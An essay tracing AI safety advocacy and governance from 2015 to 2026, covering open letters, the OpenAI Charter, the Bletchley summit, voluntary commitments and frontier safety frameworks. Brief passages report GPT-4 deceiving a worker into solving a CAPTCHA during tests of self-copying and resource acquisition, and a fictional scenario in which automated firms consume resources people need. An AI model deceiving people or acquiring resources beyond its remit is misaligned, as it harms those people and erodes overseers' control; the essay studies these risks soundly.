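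Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology, and above all encouraging teams to merge. They would also direct research towards kinds of AI where cutting corners on safety brings little advantage, in other words those with a low alignment tax. Their advice on information is harder to use, because secrecy about capabilities may slow a race but also makes it harder for teams to build the trust that an agreement needs. The model does not cover the disclosure of safety measures.

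The percentages illustrate the model's logic and are not forecasts, since nobody has measured *e* or *μ* for real companies. The model assumes that every pair of teams is equally hostile, that teams know capabilities either perfectly or not at all, and that no government, customer or insurer punishes recklessness. Teams also settle on their final choices immediately, whereas real developers would react to each other over years and might learn from small accidents. Perhaps the most important simplification for judging outreach is that all teams agree on how much danger a given shortcut adds. Real developers disagree about this, and one that underestimates the danger might become more careful if someone corrected it.

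### The open letter, the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the field's arguments to a wide audience and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Over the first weekend of 2015, a new non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, gathered AI researchers and others in Puerto Rico and circulated an open letter. More than 150 people had signed it when the institute published it on 12 January, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, Musk, the founders of DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

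The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, wanted a text acceptable to both worried researchers and doubters. Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided talk of danger was maligning the field, signed too. In four paragraphs, the signatories praised AI's potential and called for research to make it robust and beneficial. A twelve-page attachment listed research topics, such as how to verify that a system meets its specification and how people could correct one that turns out to be badly designed.

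The letter asked for more research, which researchers rarely oppose, and did not require signatories to build any system more slowly or differently. That probably explains both its wide support and its limited effect on what companies built. It did help raise money. Musk gave the institute $10 million that month, and the institute distributed grants to researchers, many of them at universities that had never worked on AGI safety. Funding had needed the least cooperation of the field's earlier recommendations, and donors carried it out first.

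Safety researchers also changed how they described their work. Everitt and colleagues compare several research agendas from 2014 to 2017. MIRI's first agenda dealt with the mathematical foundations of reasoning and decision. Later ones, from researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI itself, turned "lofty" questions about AGI into problems that people could study in existing machine-learning systems, such as how to stop a system from finding loopholes in its reward. In one agenda from Berkeley, the connection to AGI had "all but vanished". This made the work respectable among AI researchers, but it also let them take it up without accepting the warning that had prompted it. Of these agendas, only the Future of Life Institute's covered AGI's legal, economic and political consequences.

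In January 2017 the institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which it prepared for discussion, lists topics from decision theory to how to combine different people's preferences. Participants adopted 23 principles. The first is that research should aim at "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence", and *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2017) describes the others as deriving from it. Another is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. This is the same remedy as in the race model, but the principle includes no means of achieving it.

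People from DeepMind and OpenAI signed the 2017 principles, and in 2018 the California legislature endorsed them in a resolution that created no legal duties. The biologists who had met earlier at the same location had agreed on specific precautions, which their main funder soon enforced. The 2017 principles were too general for anyone to test whether a laboratory complied, and no funder or regulator enforced them.

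OpenAI went further in its Charter of April 2018. Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded the company as a non-profit in 2015, partly out of concern about who would control AGI. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit and to do the research needed to make AGI safe. It also expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. The company said this might apply, for example, if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

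This is close to the merger that Armstrong and colleagues had recommended, and it would require a large sacrifice from the company, unlike anything in the letter or the principles. But the commitment was voluntary, and nobody outside OpenAI could enforce it. OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to AGI, and it had no duty to explain its judgement. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had not invoked the commitment.

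The company did act on the expectation about publishing in February 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text. It released the model in stages until November. Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, so the precaution lost it some standing with the people it hoped to influence.

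The Charter also stated that OpenAI had to be at the forefront of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. People who had accepted the warnings about AGI thus concluded that they should build it. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, reasoned similarly. They may have been right that a careful developer at the frontier does more good than a critic outside it. In the race model's terms, though, outreach had added teams while possibly reducing hostility, and these two effects work against each other.

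### Why persuasion can decide whether rules work

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made the most systematic case for changing researchers' attitudes. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum 2017) separates the technical problem of designing safe AI from the social problem of getting developers to adopt it. It then divides the ways of influencing developers into two types.

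Extrinsic measures come from outside the AI community and are meant to work even on people who do not care about safety. They include constraints, such as a law against a dangerous design, and incentives, such as a grant for a safer one. Someone usually has to check compliance and punish violations. Punishment is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because no fine could compensate for a global catastrophe and no one might survive to impose it.

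Intrinsic measures make developers want to build safe AI. Advocates can encourage social norms, so that researchers think less of colleagues who ignore safety. They can send the message through people researchers respect, phrase it without sounding accusatory, and stigmatize harmful kinds of AI. According to Everitt and colleagues, Baum also suggests that advocates avoid talking about an AI race, because a race implies a winner and a careless race may have none, and that they treat researchers as good people whose jobs are not under threat. He also suggests asking researchers to state publicly that they care about safety and reminding them of it later, since people feel uncomfortable when they act against their declared beliefs. On this view, even an open letter that imposes no obligations might do some good.

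Baum's argument is mainly about how the two kinds of measure are linked. People react to any outside rule that covers them, and their reaction can decide whether the rule works. Baum's example is laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs. The police rarely enforce these laws, but most owners comply because they agree with them. A rule can also backfire. Some people believe that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more burning, because it would make the act a protest. AI researchers who resented a safety rule could likewise look for loopholes or move to a country without it, and officials would have trouble noticing because they understand the technology less well than the researchers do.

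Everitt and colleagues present Baum as arguing that intrinsic measures are more likely to be effective than regulation. In his own summary, Baum claims only that they are at least as important. He does not reject rules, but he wants the people who design them to study how AI researchers will respond.

Baum's evidence comes mostly from environmental protection and other fields, because few people had studied how to change the behaviour of AI researchers. A protest at Google soon afterwards supports his argument. In 2018 thousands of employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and the company decided not to renew it. The objectors included AI specialists whom Google could not easily replace, and no law required the company to act. However, they already disapproved of military work, and Google gave up only one contract. Researchers would have resisted a norm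 of slowing down their own field much more strongly.

The argument also depends on researchers making the important decisions, which was closer to true in 2017 than in 2022. Training a leading model became so expensive that OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Executives and investors then had more say over when to release a model and how much testing to pay for, and they were influenced by more than the opinion of AI scientists. Persuading staff was still useful because they could resign or protest, but executives and investors now had to be persuaded too.

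### How technical work can prepare the way for rules

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued in a November 2020 essay that technical research can make governance more likely. He used the term "governance demands" for the requirements that a government, a company or the public might want AI systems to satisfy. He thought researchers could help in three ways.

Researchers can anticipate a demand by working on a problem before officials or voters ask about it. They can legitimise the demand by showing that a solution exists. Until someone shows this, a company can tell legislators that they are asking for the impossible, and a reasonable legislator may hesitate to insist. Finally, researchers can fulfil the demand by developing the method until companies can use it.

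The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, gave people certain rights to information about decisions that computers make about them. But engineers often could not yet explain why a neural network had reached a particular decision, so lawyers and researchers argued about what information companies had to provide and whether they could provide it. Better methods of explanation would have reduced that disagreement.

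Critch used the argument to choose between research topics. He gave relatively low priority to teaching an AI what a user wants, because companies need that for their products and would pay for it anyway. He favoured work on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), on holding AI developers accountable, and on making collective decisions involving many people and AI systems. If he was right, companies often have the least reason to fund the research that matters most for safety.

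The ozone case supports only part of this reasoning. Known substitutes made it easier for governments to demand cuts in CFCs, but the same substitutes had led to nothing while there was no demand. A technical solution makes a rule easier to pass, but it may not make anyone want the rule. Companies may also use a partial solution to argue that the problem is under control and no law is needed. Critch's argument therefore gives a reason to do both technical work and outreach, and to choose technical projects with future rules in mind, but it does not show that technical work can replace outreach.

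### The field's standing at the end of 2022

Governments had shown little interest in AGI by 2018, when Everitt and colleagues reviewed public policy and remarked that policy on AGI could be said not to exist. Existing policy dealt with AI in general, and consisted mostly of public funding for industry, along with early work on ethical and legal questions. The European Union and its industrial partners had committed more than 3 billion euros to AI and robotics. Even people who took AGI seriously presented it cautiously to policymakers. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) called superintelligence a "speculative prospect" at the start of *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, their paper on how governments should prepare for it.

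By then an event resembling Goertzel's Sputnik had already occurred. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. South Korea and Japan responded with large investment programmes in AI, and in 2017 China announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. Everitt and colleagues note that talk of an arms race was increasing, although the experts they reviewed had advised against it. AlphaGo was a focusing event, but it made governments worry that they might fall behind. Safety researchers had no comparably simple proposal ready for the politicians who were suddenly paying attention.

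Official attitudes had shifted slightly by 2021, when the British government wrote in its national AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. The statement created no duties for companies. At the end of 2022, no major jurisdiction had a law in force that required an AGI developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or show that it was safe.

By rough estimates, the field had grown from a few dozen people to perhaps 400 worldwide, with about three technical researchers for every person in policy and advocacy. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all employed safety teams. But in November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had become major donors to work on AI risk, collapsed, and researchers lost grants they had been counting on.

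The field's most widely used technical product was a method of training AI systems on people's judgements about which of two attempts at a task was better. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, showed that a system could learn a task this way. They saw it as a step towards giving AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In January 2022 OpenAI reported that it had applied the method to its language models. Human raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

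Developers adopted the method quickly because it made their products better. It therefore imposed almost no alignment tax, and in ordinary use the tax may have been negative. Safety researchers disagreed about whether to welcome it. The method made models more helpful and less offensive, but it also made them much easier to sell, and it relied on people to judge the answers, which they could not expect to do for a system more capable than themselves. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained with the method, and it gained about a million users in five days.

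## 2023: Public warnings and the first response from governments

ChatGPT had 100 million users by the end of January 2023, according to one widely reported estimate. Ministers and journalists could try the technology themselves instead of relying on researchers' word that it was advancing quickly. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, which the company said scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam.

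Senior scientists also began to speak in public. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, left Google in early May to talk more openly about AI. He told a conference he was "not sure there is a solution", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. Bengio was also voicing alarm. Grace had observed in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led the effort to reduce AI risk, but two of the most eminent were now doing so. That spring, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* that AGI, once a fringe subject, had entered public debate and politics.

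### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter of 2015, published another one dated 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The letter said that the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

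The signatories wanted developers and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could keep improving and selling their existing models. The signatories also wanted new regulators for AI, official tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

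A month earlier, OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories quoted this passage and replied, "That point is now."

The signatories included Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stability AI head Emad Mostaque and three research scientists at DeepMind. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May and eventually 31,810, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*. Pranksters added some false names after people shared the letter on social media before its planned release.

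The request was more specific than anything in the 2015 letter, but it had gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it, but OpenAI had not disclosed that figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could not have applied the limit. The signatories also did not explain how anyone would verify a pause.

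No leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

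Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". If that was true, OpenAI may have spent part of the six months doing roughly what the letter asked. But it would have done so for its own reasons and without promising anything, so this can't reasonably be counted as following the advice.

### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk. The signed statement reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

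*Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) reported that more than 350 scientists and industry leaders had signed the AI extinction statement by its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell, along with three people who had not signed the March open letter: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

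The AI researcher David Krueger had proposed a single sentence, rather than a longer letter, because more people could agree to it. According to its short preamble, quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, the statement was meant to make it easier to talk about the gravest risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A professor who privately fears extinction may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues would laugh, even if many of them share her fear.

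Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the Statement on Twitter almost at once and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety, and the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentions the experts' warning in its third paragraph. The next day, at the White House with President Biden, he said that "the pioneers of artificial intelligence" had warned them about the scale of the challenge, according to Biden's *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023). The two leaders agreed to work together on AI safety. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the Statement to the European Parliament.

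### Cost, specificity and other explanations

Sunak could endorse the Statement without changing his policy because it did not specify who should act or what they should do. In March his government had proposed that existing regulators apply broad principles to AI in their own industries, and Hayward found this "pro-innovation" policy unchanged the day after the Statement appeared. By the definition used here, the Statement was barely a recommendation. The pause letter, by contrast, specified who should pause, above what threshold and for how long. A company that accepted it would have delayed its next product, and it was publicly evident that none had.

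The signatories' choices are better evidence than the politicians' reactions that it mattered how much each text demanded. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei saw both texts within ten weeks and signed only the one that asked nothing of their companies. They may have been sincere. The Future of Life Institute believed that the developers would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

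The two appeals also differed in other ways. The people who make AI signed the May statement, and a warning about a product carries more weight when its makers sign it. Hinton's departure from Google had also made front-page news between the two appeals. The March letter may have helped the May statement by making extinction a respectable subject for journalists and by making a single sentence look moderate. The letter was also aimed at companies first and governments second.

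Governments were already paying attention to AI. Biden's staff had brought AI executives to the White House in early May, and the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies had discussed AI in Hiroshima later that month. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the Statement. He also had economic reasons to hold a summit. In the press release announcing it, his government celebrated new AI offices in London and claimed that leaving the European Union let Britain act faster on AI. The Statement gave Sunak a good reason to hold the summit, but he might well have held one without it.

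It is also unclear how far the warning had persuaded Sunak. When an interviewer asked in June whether he believed in an existential risk, he talked about jobs and misuse before mentioning risks "that some would call existential", according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

### What experts recommended in 2023

Between the two appeals, from 26 April to 8 May, Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed experts on what a careful AGI developer should do from day to day, which neither appeal set out. They invited 92 experts from AGI developers, universities, think tanks and non-profits, and 51 replied. Respondents rated statements about 50 practices, 20 of which were optional to rate, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

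On average, respondents agreed with every practice. The mean score was 1.39, and an average of 85 per cent of those who rated a practice supported it. Assessing a model's risks before release and testing it for dangerous capabilities scored highest, at 1.9 each. Third-party audits, restrictions on how customers may use a model, and red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) followed at 1.8. Each of these five practices was supported by 98 per cent of respondents.

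Three practices scored much lower:

| Practice | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Tell other developers before releasing a powerful model | 0.4 |
| Avoid releasing a model much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Let other developers scrutinise one's work | 0.7 |

The second of these also met the most outright disagreement, at 16 per cent. It is a form of restraint and would deny a company the advantage of being first. Respondents supported pausing development if a test found dangerous capabilities (1.6), a conditional version of the March letter's demand. Staff of AGI developers supported this less than everyone else did, at 1.4 against 1.9. They gave even less support to notifying a government before release, at 0.5 against academics' 1.5. Neither difference was statistically significant in this small sample, and respondents were not asked for their reasons.

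Respondents from the developers nonetheless agreed more strongly overall than those from academia or civil society. The sampling makes this less surprising. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, and they acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew and that the most sympathetic may have been most likely to reply. About half the respondents worked at AGI developers, but safety specialists do not speak for the executives who set release dates. The survey therefore shows what the field wanted at the time, but it is poor evidence of what companies were willing to do.

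The wording also made agreement easy. A respondent could support "third-party model audits" without deciding who would choose the auditor, what the auditor could see or who could act on a bad result. Schuett and colleagues suspect that more detailed statements would have won less support, though they consider broad agreement a useful start. They found no public evidence that any AGI developer had a chief risk officer, a board committee on risk or an internal audit team, all of which respondents favoured. Two respondents independently suggested adding a promise to help a rival that was close to AGI, like the one in OpenAI's Charter.

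### The Bletchley summit

A week before the summit, Sunak quoted the Statement in full in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said that losing control of AI was unlikely and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it, but that leaders had to take the danger seriously when so many of the technology's own developers were warning about it. Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test companies' models, because companies should not be "marking their own homework", but it would not "rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, the kind of hesitation that Critch had hoped technical research would remove.

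About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met for a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Seven American companies had already made voluntary safety promises to the White House in July, and Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit. Sunak had invited China despite domestic objections, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

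On the first day of the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named misuse and loss of control as sources of danger, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" to make them safe, including by testing them.

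The declaration created no duties. In it, governments "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, and resolve to develop policies that may vary with each country's circumstances. It does not call for a pause, set a level of capability at which developers must stop, or provide for inspections or penalties. The word "extinction" does not appear. China and the United States could probably not have agreed on much more in the time available, and a weak text that both accepted may have been more useful than a stronger one that neither accepted.

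The second day's agreement was more concrete and had fewer parties. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. Such testing was one of the most popular practices in the survey, and it went from expert advice to a public promise in six months. However, governments would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and the agreement gave them no power to block a model that did badly in the tests.

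The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists more demanding ideas from the discussions as matters for later summits. Several participants expected that voluntary promises would eventually need a basis in law. Someone suggested treating certain models as dangerous until their developers had proved them safe, so that a model would have to pass through "gates" before release. Another proposal was for governments to test models early in training, when stopping is cheaper. Participants had readily agreed that AI might be catastrophic, but they postponed the proposals that would have obliged somebody to act on it. This fits the explanation from cost better than the reception of the two appeals does on its own.

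The summit also commissioned the international survey of the evidence, which Bengio later led. The survey resembles the shared body of evidence that Haas thought an epistemic community needs, except that governments had asked for it.

### Distraction, self-interest and weak evidence

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, objected that the warnings drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. The March letter's first footnote cites a paper that she and others had written on the dangers of large language models. She and her co-authors replied that the harm came from companies that exploited workers, took other people's data and concentrated power, and that talk of "digital minds" hid the people responsible. Legislators have limited time, and someone whom a biased system has wrongly accused has a more certain claim on it than the hypothetical victims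 of a future machine. Critics at Human Rights Watch likewise wanted scientists to focus on known risks.

The Future of Life Institute answered that the two concerns were compatible and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against present harms. The letter had also raised concerns about propaganda and job losses. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that societies could manage several risks at once. In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell went further, arguing that racism, misinformation and election interference weaken a civilisation's ability to function and are therefore risk factors for its extinction.

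These replies show that one person can consistently care about both kinds of harm, but not that a government will find time for both. The Bletchley summit provides some evidence for each side. Its declaration covers fairness, bias and privacy, and participants urged governments to tackle current harms with equal energy, but the declaration's agenda for action concerns only frontier AI. Researchers have since tested in experiments whether such warnings distract the public from current harms.

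Other critics suspected the companies' motives. *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), published the day the Statement appeared, raised in its headline the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy. A company that calls its product a possible threat to humanity also advertises how powerful the product is. Regulation could help such a company too. Two weeks before the Statement, Altman had told a Senate committee that the most capable models should need a government licence. OpenAI could easily afford the lawyers and tests this would require, while a start-up or a group of volunteers might not. Gebru pointed out that some of those giving the warning had "poured billions of dollars into these companies". In June, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act, which suggests that the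 company preferred to choose its own rules.

The charge fits some signatories much better than others. Hinton gave up a job at Google, and the professors of public health and climate science who signed had no AI products to sell. The pause proposed in the March letter would have hurt the leading companies most. It might have helped their rivals, including Musk and Mostaque, though the institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Meta, whose leaders did not sign, was sharing its models much more freely than OpenAI, and it too had a commercial reason to dislike licences.

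A financial motive doesn't make a warning false. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Suspicion about a company's motives is a good reason to read its proposed rules closely, especially the size at which a model would need a licence, but it is weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

The complaint about evidence is harder to answer, because the Statement gives no argument, probability or account of how extinction would happen. It shows only that eminent people were worried. Sceptics recalled that the industry had repeatedly promised self-driving cars and failed to deliver them. Bengio and Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who doubted the danger, jointly called for a clearer description of the concrete risks.

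The Future of Life Institute offered two examples. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model built to design medicines could also design new biochemical weapons, and testers had prompted GPT-4 to trick a worker into solving a CAPTCHA. Both examples are alarming, but in each a person had set the system to do harm, so neither shows an AI pursuing its own goals. The institute conceded that it might be wrong about AGI and based its case on how much was at stake if it was right. *TASRA* tries to supply the missing mechanism with fictional scenarios, which make a danger easier to imagine but don't show how likely it is. In one, companies hand over management to software until a network of automated firms supplies itself and uses up resources that people need to live.

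Hendrycks compared the signatories to the nuclear scientists of the 1930s, who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb. The comparison makes the evidence of 2023 seem stronger than it was, because the signatories, unlike Szilard, could not point to a measurement that would test their fear.

With this little evidence, an argument from high stakes supports light precautions more easily than burdensome ones. Sunak accepted the argument as a reason to fund testing but not to legislate, which was a defensible position in 2023. However, the governments at Bletchley did not agree on what test results would justify legislation.

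## 2023 to 2026: How far companies adopted what was recommended

While governments were still deciding whether to legislate, they asked AI companies for voluntary commitments, public promises that carry no legal penalty if broken. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight such commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies made almost the same promises that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Some closely resembled what safety researchers had been asking for. Companies promised to red-team new models, work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

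### What 16 companies promised the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had done what they promised. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text, and searched what each company had published up to 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 items and agreed on 363, about three-quarters. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

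One indicator covers a promise to empower trust and safety teams, which deal with product abuse. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Adobe described its AI ethics engineering team, and Anthropic described safety as a goal of the whole company, but neither showed that a trust and safety team had any power, so both scored 0. Only Google and Inflection scored 1, for documents about checking models before launch and giving these teams the tools to block malicious users. Inflection got its point even though Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

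OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent, although Wang and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives 52.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
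| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Apply AI to major social problems and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper reports two averages for model weights. The abstract gives 17 per cent, with 11 companies at zero. In the detailed results, Palantir, one of those 11, receives full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent and leaves ten companies at zero. The highest score in the table also needs caution, because half the companies made no audio or image models and received full credit by default for marking them. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way.

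The study measures disclosure, which may differ a good deal from conduct. A score of 0 means the researchers found no adequate public document, but only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may protect its model weights well without publishing how, since the details would help a thief. A company could also earn a point by publishing a suitable description, whether or not it acted on it. OpenAI received full marks for red teaming, but the *Washington Post* had reported that it rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. A whistleblower told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded press reports and leaks, to judge every company on material it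 controlled. This made the comparison fairer, but it removed the evidence most likely to contradict a company's own account.

The wording of the commitments also made them hard to break. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that a company could arguably keep its promise to reward people who report flaws even if its scheme excluded many problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. He said OpenAI's scheme excluded all problems with its models, yet Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks based on evidence up to the end of that year. OpenAI may have changed the scheme by then, or the assessors may have interpreted the vague promise differently. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market so, read literally, it let a company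 release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it.

Even a high score doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but companies do that anyway to sell their products. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. More convincing evidence of change is that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, access to their models for testing. They were the only two companies to earn the point for sharing information with government.

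### Dangerous-capability tests become company policy

Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI let a small team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The CAPTCHA trick was part of this work. The team later became METR. Schuett and colleagues noted that spring that ARC was also developing a standard for such tests, aimed at leading AI companies. In May, researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and non-profits published a paper arguing that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and use the results to guide decisions about training and release.

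Company policies followed quickly. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published one in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early frameworks all included tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, and all set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate.

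This is one of the better-documented cases of researchers influencing companies. ARC's testers had also helped develop the idea of a scaling policy, and the first frameworks appeared before any law required them. But the advice came partly from inside the companies, because several of the researchers who recommended the tests worked for the companies that adopted them.

In May 2024, at the summit in Seoul that followed the one at Bletchley, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level, which was a conditional form of the pause that none of the companies would accept in March 2023.

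Four companies had published frameworks by the autumn of 2024, and twelve by the end of 2025. Mistral (France) and Zhipu (China, now called Z.ai) had signed in Seoul but still had no framework in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

Safety frameworks have sometimes affected releases. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards and security that its policy required in such cases. Some places have since made it a legal requirement to publish frameworks, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the new rules in California and the European Union.

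### Independent ratings

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has examined the frameworks in the most detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

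Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a young industry would do badly against standards that older ones took decades to develop, so they calculated a second benchmark from what AI companies already do. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is largest for governance, where the best practices add up to 75 per cent and the median is 20. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve frameworks contained nothing on internal audit. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues had found no public evidence of either arrangement at any AGI developer, so progress over two and a half years was modest.

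Every framework scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Most companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often cannot predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept a commitment. The ratings record only whether a commitment appears in a document, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

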